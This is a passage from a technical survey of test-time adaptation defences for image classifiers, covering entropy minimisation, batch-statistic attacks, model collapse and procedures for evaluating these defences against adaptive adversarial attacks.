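Confidence can mislead on natural shifts as well. In *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined DeYO, a method that updates the model only on images that pass a confidence test and a second test of whether the prediction depends on the object's shape. DeYO used about 14% of the test images, and the model's predictions were correct on only 60 to 70% of those, so roughly a third of the selected images strengthened a wrong answer. Their own method minimises entropy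 where a prediction is probably right and maximises it where the prediction is probably wrong. It classes a prediction as probably right if it stays the same when the image's colour and contrast change, but changes when the image's patches are shuffled.

Ma and colleagues also raise entropy, but they change the image and leave the model alone. Their defence, REAL, extends SOAP, a purification method whose classifier also learns an auxiliary task that needs no labels. In the most successful version, the task is to give the same prediction for an image and a transformed copy, such as a rotated one. SOAP adjusts each test image to lower the auxiliary loss $A$. REAL adds the entropy $H$ and works in two stages, first lowering

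$$A(z) - \beta_{\max} H(z), \qquad \beta_{\max} = 0.25\,(1-V)^2,$$

and then lowering

$$A(z) + \beta_{\min} H(z), \qquad \beta_{\min} = 0.25\,V^2,$$

where $z$ is the working copy of the image and $V$ is its entropy divided by the maximum possible. The first stage pulls a confidently misclassified image back towards the decision boundary, and the second lets it settle into a class. A very confident prediction with $V = 0.1$ gets a weight of 0.20 in the first stage, while an uncertain one with $V = 0.8$ gets only 0.01. REAL repeats the two stages for up to five rounds, and skips images whose entropy and auxiliary loss are both below the average for clean images. Confident attacks pass the entropy half of that test, so the auxiliary loss has to catch them.

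Entropy doesn't favour the correct class, so the auxiliary task has to supply that information. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this task contributes most of the robustness. They measured the lowest accuracy across a set of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The entropy stages alone gave 21.0%, the auxiliary task alone 51.02%, and the two together 54.44%. With repeated rounds and the variable weights, the full method reached 58.29%, but its clean accuracy was 78.82%, compared with 84.07% for SOAP. Processing an image took 3.03 seconds, up from 0.69.

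Those attacks did not take the purification into account. Under an attack that did, SOAP's accuracy was 3.6%, slightly below the 4.0% of the undefended network, and REAL's was 18.7%. By comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reaches about 50% under AutoAttack. Ma and colleagues attribute part of REAL's gain to the difficulty of finding a gradient direction through the two opposing stages, so a better search might lower the 18.7% further. They also added the entropy stages to a purifier based on a generative model and reported 92.74% accuracy on clean images and 92.13% under the worst attack. A drop this small usually means that the attack was too weak.

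### Images that need different corrections

Dent uses one set of scales and shifts for a whole batch, so it could fail when only some of the images carry a perturbation. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the share of attacked images, including a batch with one attacked image and 15 natural ones. Within ten steps, Dent still improved on the static network's 43.8% accuracy at every share. They attributed this to the model already being confident about natural images, so that the attacked image dominates the update.

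That explanation holds only if the attacked image is the uncertain one. For a two-class prediction, the entropy gradient has a size of 0.178 when the leading class has a probability of 70%, and 0.007 when it has 99.9%. An attacked image misclassified with 99.9% confidence therefore has about a twenty-fifth of the influence of a natural image at 70%, so the natural images determine the correction. Wang and colleagues' test did not include the high-confidence attacks that later removed most of Dent+'s advantage, so it doesn't show that mixed batches are safe in general.

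Batch size matters most when the defence recomputes the normalisation statistics. Dent kept its accuracy at every batch size that Wang and colleagues tried, from 1 to 256, when it used the stored means and variances, but with new statistics its accuracy fell rapidly as batches shrank below ten images. If a feature has one value per image, the mean in a batch of one equals that value, so subtracting the mean always gives zero and the next layer gets no information from the feature. Most features in an image network have values at many positions, so subtracting the mean removes the feature's average level but keeps some of the variation within the image.

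In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Tent on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 types of corruption, at the highest severity. A ResNet-50 with batch normalisation classified 18.0% of the images correctly without adaptation. With Tent running on one image at a time, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. They did not reset the model between images, so bad updates may have added to the damage from poor batch statistics.

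Group normalisation and layer normalisation compute their statistics within each image, so the statistics don't depend on the rest of the batch. Entropy updates can still lower accuracy in models that use them. With one image at a time, Tent raised the accuracy of a vision transformer with layer normalisation from 29.9% to 47.7%, but lowered that of a ResNet-50 with group normalisation from 30.6% to 21.5%.

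A large batch can also give misleading statistics if its images are too similar, as when a camera is pointed at one object. Suppose a feature responds to whiskers and every image in the batch shows a cat. The feature's value is high on all of them, so subtracting the batch mean removes much of the evidence for "cat". When Niu and colleagues sorted the test images by class, Tent's accuracy on the batch-normalised ResNet-50 was 2.1%.

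Operators can check for this kind of failure without labels by submitting the same image several times, each time among different images, and counting how often the predicted class changes. A static model in normal use predicts the same class every time.

### Images that harm others

Because images in a batch can affect each other's predictions, an attacker who controls a few of them can cause errors on other people's unaltered images, as Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. They tested six adaptation methods with batches of 200 images. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images made the model assign a chosen wrong class to a chosen benign photograph in 92.8 to 99.5% of trials, depending on the method. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same types of corruption to CIFAR-10, ten malicious images succeeded in about a quarter of trials and forty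 succeeded in 83 to 93%.

Wu and colleagues also tested an attack on the predictions for all the other images in the batch. With 20 malicious images out of 200, the error rate on the benign ImageNet-C images rose from 43–48% to 70–79%. These are worst cases, because the attacker knew the model's weights and could see the other images in the batch. But the attacker did not need to know which adaptation method was running, since the attack worked through the recomputed means and variances that all six methods shared.

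Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, replaced the batch mean with the median. Suppose a feature takes the values 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on five images, so the mean and median are both 5. If an attacker changes the 3 to 103, the mean rises to 25 but the median rises only to 6. Park and colleagues proved that a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount, whereas the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as fewer than half the values are malicious. Their method requires no retraining, and it improved robustness for all seven adaptation methods tested, on three datasets and against four kinds of attack.

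The proof covers only the centre of the distribution, not its spread. MedBN still computes the variance by averaging squared distances from the median, so one extreme value can inflate it. In the example, the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to about 43, and normalisation then squeezes the four benign values almost to a single point. Park and colleagues also tried a median-based measure of spread, which gave strong protection but reduced accuracy substantially, so they kept the average.

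They also checked whether filters that discard uncertain predictions would remove the malicious images. These images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% of what remained afterwards. Most had low entropy, so the filters treated them as reliable.

Wu and colleagues tried other defences on ImageNet-C. Starting from an adversarially trained model reduced the attack's success rate by about 80% when the batch contained eight malicious images, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. They then blended the stored statistics with the batch's own. Putting 60% of the weight on the stored values held an attack with 20 malicious images to a success rate of about 20% against an adversarially trained model, without reducing accuracy on corrupted images. Using only stored statistics in the last few layers helped further, although an attacker with more images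 could still overcome both measures.

A defence can also prevent images from affecting each other's predictions, but it has to use stored statistics, give each image its own scales and shifts, reset after every prediction and leave batch-level terms out of the loss. Dent+ doesn't meet the last condition because its loss includes an information-maximisation term. Wu and colleagues note that methods which adapt to one image at a time avoid the risk but usually perform worse on natural shifts.

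Separating users into different batches isn't enough to protect them if the model keeps its updates, because an attack in one batch can damage the weights used for later ones. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies an attacker who queries the same online model as ordinary users. The attacker can alter only their own images, and the paper measures success by the error rate on everyone else's. An operator would probably first learn of the damage when a user reports that an ordinary photograph was mislabelled. If the original model classifies that photograph correctly when given it alone, the next step is to check the rest of its batch and the earlier batches, which requires a log of both.

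### Updates that accumulate

Many adaptation methods never reset, because they are meant to learn from a long stream of images. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this goes wrong. Errors accumulate when the model learns from its own mistakes, and the model forgets what it learned in training as its parameters drift from their original values.

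In the worst case, the model collapses and assigns every image to the same class. Minimising plain entropy does not penalise this and can encourage it. Suppose an update slightly raises the score for "cat" on all images. The model now favours "cat" for more images, so the next update raises the score again. Once every prediction is certain, the gradient is close to zero and further updates barely change the model.

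Niu and colleagues observed this sequence in a group-normalised ResNet-50 on photographs with severe noise. The gradient's size rose sharply, then fell almost to zero, while the predictions concentrated on one class. Earlier signs also appeared in the network's features, which became more strongly correlated with each other. The classifier began to associate the average of all the features with a particular class, when it should have favoured none. With moderate noise, the gradient stayed in a stable range and adaptation worked.

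Several methods try to prevent collapse by choosing which images to learn from. EATA skips an image if its entropy is above 0.4 times the maximum, a threshold of 0.92 for ten classes. It also skips images whose predictions resemble those it has already used, and penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the original task. The entropy threshold is permissive. A prediction split evenly between "cat" and "dog" has an entropy of 0.69, so EATA would still learn from an image exactly on the boundary between the two classes.

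SAR, an earlier method by Niu and colleagues, uses the same entropy threshold but computes the update differently. It moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises entropy most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the parameters as they were before the move. This favours parameter values around which entropy changes slowly, so one misleading image does less damage. SAR also tracks a running average of the entropy and, if that average becomes abnormally low, restores the parameters the model had before adaptation.

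Its 2025 successor, SAR², responds to the early signs inside the network. It keeps an average feature vector for each class and adds two penalties to the loss. One discourages correlated features. The other pushes the classifier to be as uncertain as possible about the mean of these class averages, so that it favours no class.

Niu and colleagues compared these methods under three difficult conditions, using the group-normalised ResNet-50 and the most severe corruptions:

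| Method | One image at a time (%) | Images sorted by class (%) | Mixed corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Tent | 21.5 | 22.0 | 13.4 |
| EATA | 36.5 | 31.6 | 38.1 |
| SAR | 34.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| SAR² | 53.8 | 51.7 | 43.3 |

In a harder test, the model adapted to each type of corruption in turn, with the images sorted by class and no reset between corruptions. SAR's average accuracy dropped to 27.4%, below the unadapted model's, while SAR² reached 49.3%. The best current methods can therefore adapt for a long time without collapsing, at least on natural corruptions.

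These filters are unreliable against an attacker because they remove uncertain images, whereas PGD mostly produces confident errors. SAR's automatic reset could also come too late, since wrong predictions can accumulate well before the average entropy looks abnormal.

Dent avoids the problem by resetting after every batch. Wang and colleagues warned that dynamic defences could drift and left open the question of when to reset. For security, it seems fairly clear that a defence should reset after every batch unless strong evidence shows that carrying updates forward improves robustness. For natural shifts, frequent resets lose more of the accuracy that adaptation could gain. MEMO, which adapts to transformed copies of each image and then resets, was stable in Niu and colleagues' tests but raised the ResNet-50's accuracy only from 30.6% to about 31%.

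### Natural shifts where adaptation hurts or does nothing

Average results can hide conditions in which a user would be better off without adaptation. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran three methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with 10,000 images for each. They started each combination with a fresh copy of an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10.

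On average, Tent improved accuracy by 13.29 percentage points. Recomputing the batch statistics alone improved it by 12.17 points, so the entropy updates added only about one point. The updates helped most under severe noise. In the hardest condition, the unadapted model classified 27.08% of images correctly, recomputing the statistics raised this to 63.73%, and Tent reached 66.96%.

Tent lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 conditions, and the other two methods did so in 7. Nearly all of these were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, under which the original model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, such as 1.14 points for Tent at the lowest severity of the brightness change, but they could matter for a camera that is rarely used in bad conditions. If it alternated between that brightness change and the hardest noise condition, where Tent gains 39.88 points,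 adaptation would lower its average accuracy once the mild condition made up more than about 97% of the images.

EATA, the third method, was almost inactive. Its accuracy differed from that of recomputed statistics by an average of 0.09 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to its filters, and their settings suggest that the filter for repetitive predictions was responsible. It rejected any image whose prediction had a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the running average of earlier predictions. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, no prediction can have a similarity below 0.32, so the filter rejects every image. With 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.03, and confident predictions can pass. The result is therefore weak evidence about a well-tuned EATA, but it shows that a method can appear to work while its gradient updates are effectively off. Logging the share of images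 that contribute to an update would reveal this.

The study also tested batch size on six of the corruptions. Tent's average accuracy was 83.82% with batches of 32, 85.06% with 128 and 84.77% with 512. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates for the same number of images, which may explain the slight decline from 128 to 512.

None of the three methods collapsed over a stream of 256 batches without resets. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other images, Tent's accuracy on it was 76.37%, up from 74.37% the first time. This setting has ten classes and is much easier than Niu and colleagues' severe tests, which have 1,000. Stability here is therefore weak evidence of stability in other settings, particularly when an attacker chooses some of the images.

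### Checklist for deployment

- On labelled images from the intended setting, both natural and attacked, confident predictions are clearly more accurate than uncertain ones.
- Batches contain well over ten images from a mix of classes. Otherwise the defence uses stored statistics, or the network uses group or layer normalisation.
- An image gets the same predicted class whatever other images are in its batch. This is essential if strangers can submit images to the same batch.
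- The defence restores the weights and the optimiser's state after every batch. If it carries updates forward, the operator monitors the share of predictions in each class, the average entropy and the size of the gradient, and can restore the original model at any time.
- The log records which images shared a batch and how many contributed to each update.
- Adaptation doesn't lower accuracy on clean and mildly corrupted images by more than the operator can accept, given how common they are in use.

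## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows about it

The argument for Dent is that it has the last-move advantage, because it updates the model after the attacker has submitted the image. Wang and colleagues added that an attacker who improves an image step by step is always working with a "stale gradient". The attacker computes each change using the model adapted to the previous version of the image, but the defence adapts the model again when the new version arrives.

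Neither argument accounts for the update rule staying the same. Dent resets before every batch and normally uses no randomness, so the same batch always produces the same updated model. An attacker who has the weights and the code can run the update privately any number of times before submitting an input. For this attacker, the update and the prediction together are a single function of the input, $g(x) = f(x;\theta(x))$, where $\theta(x)$ are the parameters after the update. This function is more complicated than an ordinary network, but it stays fixed while the attacker searches for an adversarial example.

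The stale gradient is a real obstacle to some attacks, though. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change to the image is

$$\frac{dg}{dx} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{dx}.$$

The term $\partial f/\partial x$ treats the updated parameters as fixed, and the product after it accounts for the image's influence on the update. A standard attack library computes only $\partial f/\partial x$, because PyTorch does not normally record an optimiser's steps for differentiation. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers the true class's lead by 2 with the parameters fixed, but also changes the update, which raises the lead by 3. The attack therefore brightens the pixel, and the lead grows by 1. An attack that makes many such mistakes will miss adversarial examples, and the defence will appear robust.

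Wang and colleagues tested one attack that avoids this problem by running AutoAttack on the static model and submitting the resulting images to Dent. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained network classified 42.0% of these images correctly without Dent and 50.0% with it. For an ordinarily trained network at 1.5/255, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 82.5%. They concluded that the defence still benefits from moving last. Transferring attacks from the static model was a good test, but AutoAttack was unsuitable for generating them.

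### What the attacker knows and controls

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, the paper that re-tested Dent+, sets out the contest as a game. One round has four steps:

1. The defender trains a model on labelled data.
2. The attacker receives a batch of labelled test images and perturbs each one within the budget. The attacker knows the trained model, the training data and the update rule.
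3. The defender receives the perturbed images without their labels and updates the model.
4. A referee measures the updated model's accuracy on those same images.

The updated model doesn't have to work on any other images, which gives the defender some freedom that a static model lacks.

Real systems process one batch after another, which raises further questions about what the attacker knows. Chen and colleagues use the term private randomness for anything the defender draws at random after the attacker has submitted the batch. An attacker may know how the defender makes these draws, but can't know the results in advance. A defence that carries weight updates from one batch to the next also has an internal state, which the attacker may or may not be able to see. If the current weights leak after every round, the attacker can target them directly. Dent resets between batches, so it has no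 such state to leak, and attacking it over many batches means repeating the one-round attack.

The order of the images also matters. In a naturally ordered game, the attacker can perturb the batches but cannot choose which images are in them. In an adversarially ordered game, the attacker collects many images and chooses which to send together. Chen and colleagues pointed out that all earlier work had assumed natural ordering, which favours the defender.

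An evaluation must also specify how many images in a batch the attacker controls. Chen and colleagues let the attacker perturb all of them, while Croce and colleagues let the attacker control either one image or the whole batch. Strong assumptions about the attacker suit a worst-case test, but *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* warns that they can overstate the danger to a deployed system. For example, someone attacking a public service might know an open model's weights but be unable to see other users' images.

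### What the last move could be worth

In principle, moving last can help the defender a great deal. Suppose the defender has two models and the attacker has two perturbations. Model A misclassifies the image only under perturbation 1, and model B only under perturbation 2. If the defender has to commit to a model first, the attacker can always win by picking the perturbation that fools it, but a defender who sees the perturbation first can always pick the model that classifies the image correctly.

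Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, analysed the general case. Let $V$ be a clean labelled batch, $V'$ its attacked version, and $L(F,V')$ the error of model $F$ on that version. A static defender chooses $F$ first, so the attacker maximises the error of a known model. This is a minimax problem. If the defender chooses $F$ after the attack, the problem becomes maximin, and its value can't be higher. A defence such as Dent lies between the two, because it must follow a rule $\Gamma$ fixed in advance and sees only the unlabelled images $U'$:

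$$\mathbb{E}_V\Big[\max_{V'}\min_F L(F,V')\Big] \;\le\; \min_\Gamma \mathbb{E}_V\Big[\max_{V'} L(\Gamma(U'),V')\Big] \;\le\; \min_F \mathbb{E}_V\Big[\max_{V'} L(F,V')\Big].$$

The inequality on the right holds because a rule can always ignore the test images and return the static model. The best rule therefore does at least as well as the static model, although a badly chosen rule can do worse.

The value on the left is misleadingly optimistic. Chen and colleagues showed that it is zero for binary classification if the class of models is flexible enough, because for each attacked batch there is then a model that fits it perfectly. But the defender needs the labels to find that model. In the two-model example, the defender may see model A predict "cat" and model B predict "dog" without knowing which is right.

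Chen and colleagues also proved that an adaptive method without access to the test labels can sometimes do much better than any static model. In their example, the two classes are clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The noise is so large that a small training set gives only a rough estimate of $\mu$, and the attacker can shift every coordinate slightly. For suitable dimensions, noise levels and amounts of training data, every static classifier has an expected error of at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\nu)$, while an adaptive method has an error of at most $\nu$. With $\nu = 0.05$, the static classifier's error is at least 47.5% and the adaptive method's is at most 5%.

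The method trains a linear classifier on part of the labelled data and holds out the rest. When an attacked point arrives, it makes two copies of the classifier and tilts one until the point is firmly in the positive class and the other until it is firmly in the negative class. It then tests both copies on the held-out examples and chooses the one with fewer errors, counting points too close to the boundary as errors. Tilting towards the wrong class causes more errors, and with enough examples the difference is measurable. The chosen copy may be poor on other points, but it is used only to classify this one.

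This proof gives little support to entropy minimisation. The method in the proof works because labelled data helps it choose between the two classes, whereas Dent has no labelled data during use and tends to favour the class the model already rates as more likely. The defences that did well in Chen and colleagues' experiments also used labelled data, since they retrained the whole model after the attack.

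### Attacks on a model that responds

To attack an adaptive defence, the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{U'} L_a(F^*, U') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F^* \in \arg\min_F L_d(F, U').$$

Here $L_a$ is the attacker's loss, which uses the true labels, and $L_d$ is the defender's, such as entropy. This bilevel problem is hard because the attacked images $U'$ appear in both levels. PGD can usually find images that a fixed model misclassifies, but submitting those images changes the model.

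Chen and colleagues' simplest approach to this problem is the fixed point attack, which alternates between the two sides:

```
start with the static model
repeat T + 1 times:
    find perturbations that fool the current model
    run the defence on the perturbed batch to get the next model
    record the next model's accuracy on that batch
submit the recorded batch with the lowest accuracy
```

With $T = 0$, this is an ordinary transfer attack from the static model. With more rounds, the attacker hopes to find a batch that still fools the model after it has adapted to that batch. But the search can cycle. If the defence responds to perturbation 1 with a model that fails only on perturbation 2, and to perturbation 2 with a model that fails only on perturbation 1, the attacker keeps switching between the two without ever fooling the model adapted to the current one.

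The greedy model space attack (GMSA) keeps every model from the earlier rounds and looks for perturbations that fool all of them. In the example, it would search for a perturbation 3 that fools both models. This should work because adversarial examples often transfer between similar models, so images that fool a range of the models the defence might produce will probably fool the one it does produce. The GMSA-AVG version maximises the average loss over the collected models, and the GMSA-MIN version maximises the loss on whichever model currently has the lowest loss.

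For some defences the difference is large. Chen and colleagues' tests included a defence that retrained a network so that clean and attacked images had similar internal features. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 54.0% under the fixed point attack but only 5.5% under GMSA-AVG.

GMSA requires more computation because each PGD step needs a gradient from every collected model. Chen and colleagues used $T = 2$ against Dent+, with 14 searches of 100 steps per image. A transfer attack with these settings takes 1,400 gradient computations per image. The fixed point attack takes 4,200, and GMSA-AVG takes 8,400 because its three rounds target one, two and then three models. GMSA-MIN also takes more steps in later rounds, for a total of 19,600.

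### Dent under stronger attacks

Chen and colleagues tested Dent+ with its original settings on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images, using seven adversarially trained models from RobustBench. Wang and colleagues had used three of these models, which came from Carmon and colleagues, Wong and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues. The other four came from Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), Sehwag and colleagues (2020), Yisen Wang and colleagues (2020), and Hendrycks and colleagues (2019).

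Their PGD attack tried to make the static model as confident as possible in a wrong class. Raising the probability of a wrong class directly works badly, because the gradient of a softmax probability is proportional to that probability and almost vanishes when it is near zero. They therefore used the class scores, running five searches from random starting points to raise the highest wrong-class score relative to the true class's score, and nine more that each targeted a different wrong class. From the 14 results, they chose the image with the highest probability for a wrong class and submitted it to Dent+.

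| Static model | Static model under AutoAttack (%) | AutoAttack run on Dent+ (%) | AutoAttack transferred to Dent+ (%) | High-confidence PGD transferred to Dent+ (%) | Same PGD attack, images sorted by class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Xia and Wang | 58.0 | 78.8 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 50.4 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 57.3 | 80.1 | 61.7 | 58.4 | 51.8 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 54.9 | 76.5 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 50.1 |
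| Yisen Wang and colleagues | 53.6 | 75.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 | 49.0 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 51.8 | 77.2 | 58.4 | 54.2 | 48.1 |
| Wong and colleagues | 42.4 | 69.7 | 48.9 | 44.1 | 40.1 |
| Ding and colleagues | 39.7 | 62.8 | 44.8 | 39.9 | 36.2 |

When AutoAttack was run directly on the defence, Dent+ appeared to add between 20.8 and 27.3 points of robustness. Under the transferred PGD attack, the gain was between 0.2 and 2.4 points. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the static models were tested against the four attacks in AutoAttack, while Dent+ was tested only against PGD.

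The fixed point attack and GMSA gave results within a point of those from the transferred PGD attack. Dent+ changes the model too little to require a more elaborate attack than transferred PGD. Six steps at a learning rate of 0.006 move each scale or shift by roughly 0.04 at most, which is rarely enough to overcome a large lead for the wrong class, and the entropy term tends to preserve that lead.

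The transfer attack also takes little computation, because the attacker only has to attack a static model and never runs Dent+. The defender has to compute six updates for every image, including clean ones. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the computation needed for the defence scales with that needed for the attack. It is also the opposite of what Croce and colleagues hoped, which was that a defender's extra computation might force even more on the attacker.

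#### Sorting the images

The last column of the table comes from an adversarially ordered game, in which the attacker perturbed up to 256 images at a time, sorted them by class and sent them in that order. Under the same PGD attack, Dent+ was now 2.3 to 7.6 points worse than no defence.

The information-maximisation term is the likely cause. A set of 256 images from ten classes has about 26 per class, so a sorted batch of 128 contains only about five classes. Confident and correct predictions would give a loss of $-\log 5$, or −1.61. The lowest possible loss is −2.30, which Dent+ can reach only by assigning about half the images to classes that are not in the batch.

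Ordinary use can also produce batches with few classes, so anyone who uses a batch-level term should run this test even if they don't expect an attacker to control the order of the inputs.

### Why AutoAttack overestimated the robustness

When AutoAttack runs on the adapting model, it follows incomplete gradients for the reason given above. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and should have made up for this, left the Wong model's accuracy unchanged at 52.3% in Wang and colleagues' breakdown for plain Dent.

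There are at least two possible explanations. Square Attack relies on small differences in the model's scores, and Croce and colleagues note that forcing a classifier to be confident almost everywhere flattens these differences. AutoAttack also stops perturbing an image once it succeeds. For a static model this just saves time, but for Dent it changes the batch, and therefore the update for the remaining images. A perturbation that AutoAttack finds in one batch may then fail when the evaluator tests all the images together again.

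Transferring AutoAttack's images from the static model avoids the incomplete gradients but creates other problems. AutoAttack stops as soon as the prediction is wrong, so the image is often just across the decision boundary, where a small update can restore the correct prediction. By default, it also returns the original image if the attack fails or if the model had already misclassified that image.

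For the Carmon model, AutoAttack failed on 573 of the 1,000 images, and the static model misclassified another 120 without any attack. About 693 of the images that reached Dent+ in the transfer test were therefore unaltered. Croce and colleagues found the same problem when testing another adaptive defence. Its accuracy was 60.9% on transferred AutoAttack images, but fell to 52.2% when they transferred the perturbations that had raised the loss most, including those that had failed to fool the static model. The static model's own accuracy was 53.9%.

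#### Does Dent hide its gradients?

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that Dent does more than obscure the gradients an attacker needs. Its updates introduce no operation that breaks differentiation or makes it numerically unstable. The updates are also deterministic, so the gradients are not random. Finally, a single update already improves robustness, so the effect doesn't depend on gradients vanishing or exploding over many steps.

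The first two replies are correct but don't help the defence much. A differentiable update can still mislead an attack that fails to differentiate through it, and a deterministic one is easier for the attacker to simulate. The reply about single updates relies on AutoAttack results, which support it only if AutoAttack measures the defence properly. If the stale-gradient argument is right, the attacker's gradient doesn't match the model that makes the prediction.

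The comparison between attacks is better evidence. An attacker with white-box access to the full defence has all the information used in a transfer attack, so a competent white-box attack should lower accuracy at least as much. Against Dent+, the transfer attack lowered accuracy by at least 19 points more than the white-box attack did for every model. Whether or not this counts as gradient obfuscation in the usual sense, most of the apparent robustness came from the white-box attack's failure to find adversarial examples that existed.

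### Attacks for defences that are hard to differentiate

If a defence takes only a few smooth steps, the attacker can record the updates and differentiate through all of them to get the full derivative. This requires storing the intermediate values of every step, and over many steps the gradients can vanish or explode. The method should be feasible for the six steps of Dent+, although neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues reported trying it.

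When full differentiation fails, attackers usually use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real defence to compute the loss, but replace it with a simpler, differentiable operation to compute the gradient. For a purifier that changes an image only slightly, the replacement can be the identity, which returns its input unchanged. If the purifier turns a red value of 100 into 98, and the gradient at the purified image points towards a brighter red, the attacker raises the original 100 to 101.

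A better substitute can make the attack much stronger. Croce and colleagues attacked a multi-step purifier by averaging the gradients from all the intermediate images, which pushed the whole sequence towards a wrong class. For defences that update the model, the simplest form of BPDA treats the updated parameters as constants. This alone reduced the accuracy of one defence, which corrected a network's activations, from 34.5% to 5.6%. AutoAttack in effect used the same approximation against Dent+, and it failed. One unsuccessful attempt with BPDA is therefore not evidence of robustness.

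Randomness needs separate treatment. If the defence adds noise or samples random crops, a gradient from one run may suit only that run. Expectation over transformation (EoT) averages the gradient over $n$ runs with different random draws $\xi_i$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{x'} L\big(f(x';\xi_i),\,y\big).$$

Croce and colleagues used between 4 and 200 random draws for expectation over transformation (EoT), depending on the defence. More draws reduce the noise in the gradient, but each one requires another run of the defence. Recent evaluations still use EoT. *ATAC* (2025), a defence for the vision-language model CLIP, was tested against a purpose-built attack that included it. EoT also suits an attacker who controls only one image in a batch, because averaging over random choices of the other images favours a perturbation that doesn't depend on them.

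Decision-based attacks use only the predicted class, without gradients or scores. The attacker submits images and uses the predictions to find a direction in which the decision boundary is close. RayS is an efficient example for the l-infinity norm. These attacks are particularly useful against a defence that mainly changes confidence. Croce and colleagues tested such a defence, which altered each image to make the classifier more confident in its existing prediction. Its published robust accuracy was 79.2%, but under RayS with 10,000 queries it was 66.6%, the same as the static model.

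### A test procedure

RobustBench does not offer a ready-made test for these defences. Its rules, as Croce and colleagues described them in 2022, exclude models that have zero gradients with respect to the input, produce random outputs, or run an optimisation during inference. A leaderboard needs an attack that works about equally well on every entry, and AutoAttack can't do that for these models. In Croce and colleagues' study, the most effective attack differed from one adaptive defence to the next.

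Wang and colleagues objected that the rule disqualified Dent, and called for a benchmark in which both attacks and defences can adapt. The exclusion was still in force in 2022 but may have changed since. Some recent work still omits attacks designed around the adaptation. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests its method on batches with varying shares of attacked images, but leaves attacks that differentiate through the adaptation loop to "a separate, substantially harder study". Its results don't show how the method would perform against an attacker who knows the update rule.

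The procedure below builds on Croce and colleagues' recommendations and adds the tests that Chen and colleagues used. It starts with the attacks that take the least compute, because a defence that fails one of them needs no further testing.

1. Write down the threat model: the budget, how many images in a batch the attacker controls, who chooses the order, what the defence remembers, and which random draws stay private.
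2. Measure the static model's clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, on the same images that will test the defence. A thousand images are enough to detect a large overestimate.
3. Transfer high-confidence attacks from the static model. Use APGD or PGD with several losses, targets and restarts, and always submit the perturbed image, even if it did not fool the static model. Repeat with attacks from other robust models.
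4. Run Square Attack and RayS on the full defence, and on the static model for comparison. Keep each image's batch the same from one query to the next, unless the threat model allows it to vary.
5. Run APGD on the full defence and differentiate through the updates where possible. If the defence is too slow, develop the attack on a version with fewer steps and test the resulting images on the full version. Croce and colleagues did this for a 20-step defence, using a 5-step copy.
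6. If gradients are missing or unhelpful, try BPDA with several different substitutes.
7. If the defence is random, use EoT. Also test it with a fixed random seed, to find out how much of the gain comes from randomness and how much from adaptation.
8. Run the fixed point attack and GMSA, particularly if the defence changes many weights.
9. Write an attack for the weak point of this particular defence. If it skips uncertain images, for example, produce confident errors, as *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* does to get past confidence thresholds.
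10. Test batches with only a few attacked images, and batches sorted by class.
11. Report the lowest accuracy from any attack. If predictions depend on the batch, compare complete batches. Combining the worst result for each image from different batches would describe an attack that nobody could carry out.

Some patterns in the results suggest that the attacks are failing and that the defence is weaker than it looks:

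| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack lowers accuracy more than a multi-step attack | The multi-step search is following bad gradients |
| A transfer attack from the static model does better than a white-box attack on the full defence | The gradients ignore or misrepresent the update |
| Transferred AutoAttack images do less damage than transferred PGD images | Many of the AutoAttack images are unaltered or barely misclassified |
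| An attack written for the defence does worse than a standard one | The new attack has a poor objective or a programming error |
| Attacks from an unrelated model transfer better than attacks from the static model underneath | The static model itself masks its gradients |
| Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets more steps or restarts | The search has not converged |
| Accuracy under attack is almost as high as clean accuracy | The attack is too weak |

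## Choosing what to update: all the weights, the activations or the input

Dent changes each scale and shift so little that an image that fools the static model usually fools the adapted one too. A defence that makes larger changes could differ more from any model the attacker has seen, whether it retrains every weight, corrects the activations inside the network, or alters only the input image. Researchers have tried all three, but most of these defences were far less robust than originally reported.

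### Retraining all the weights

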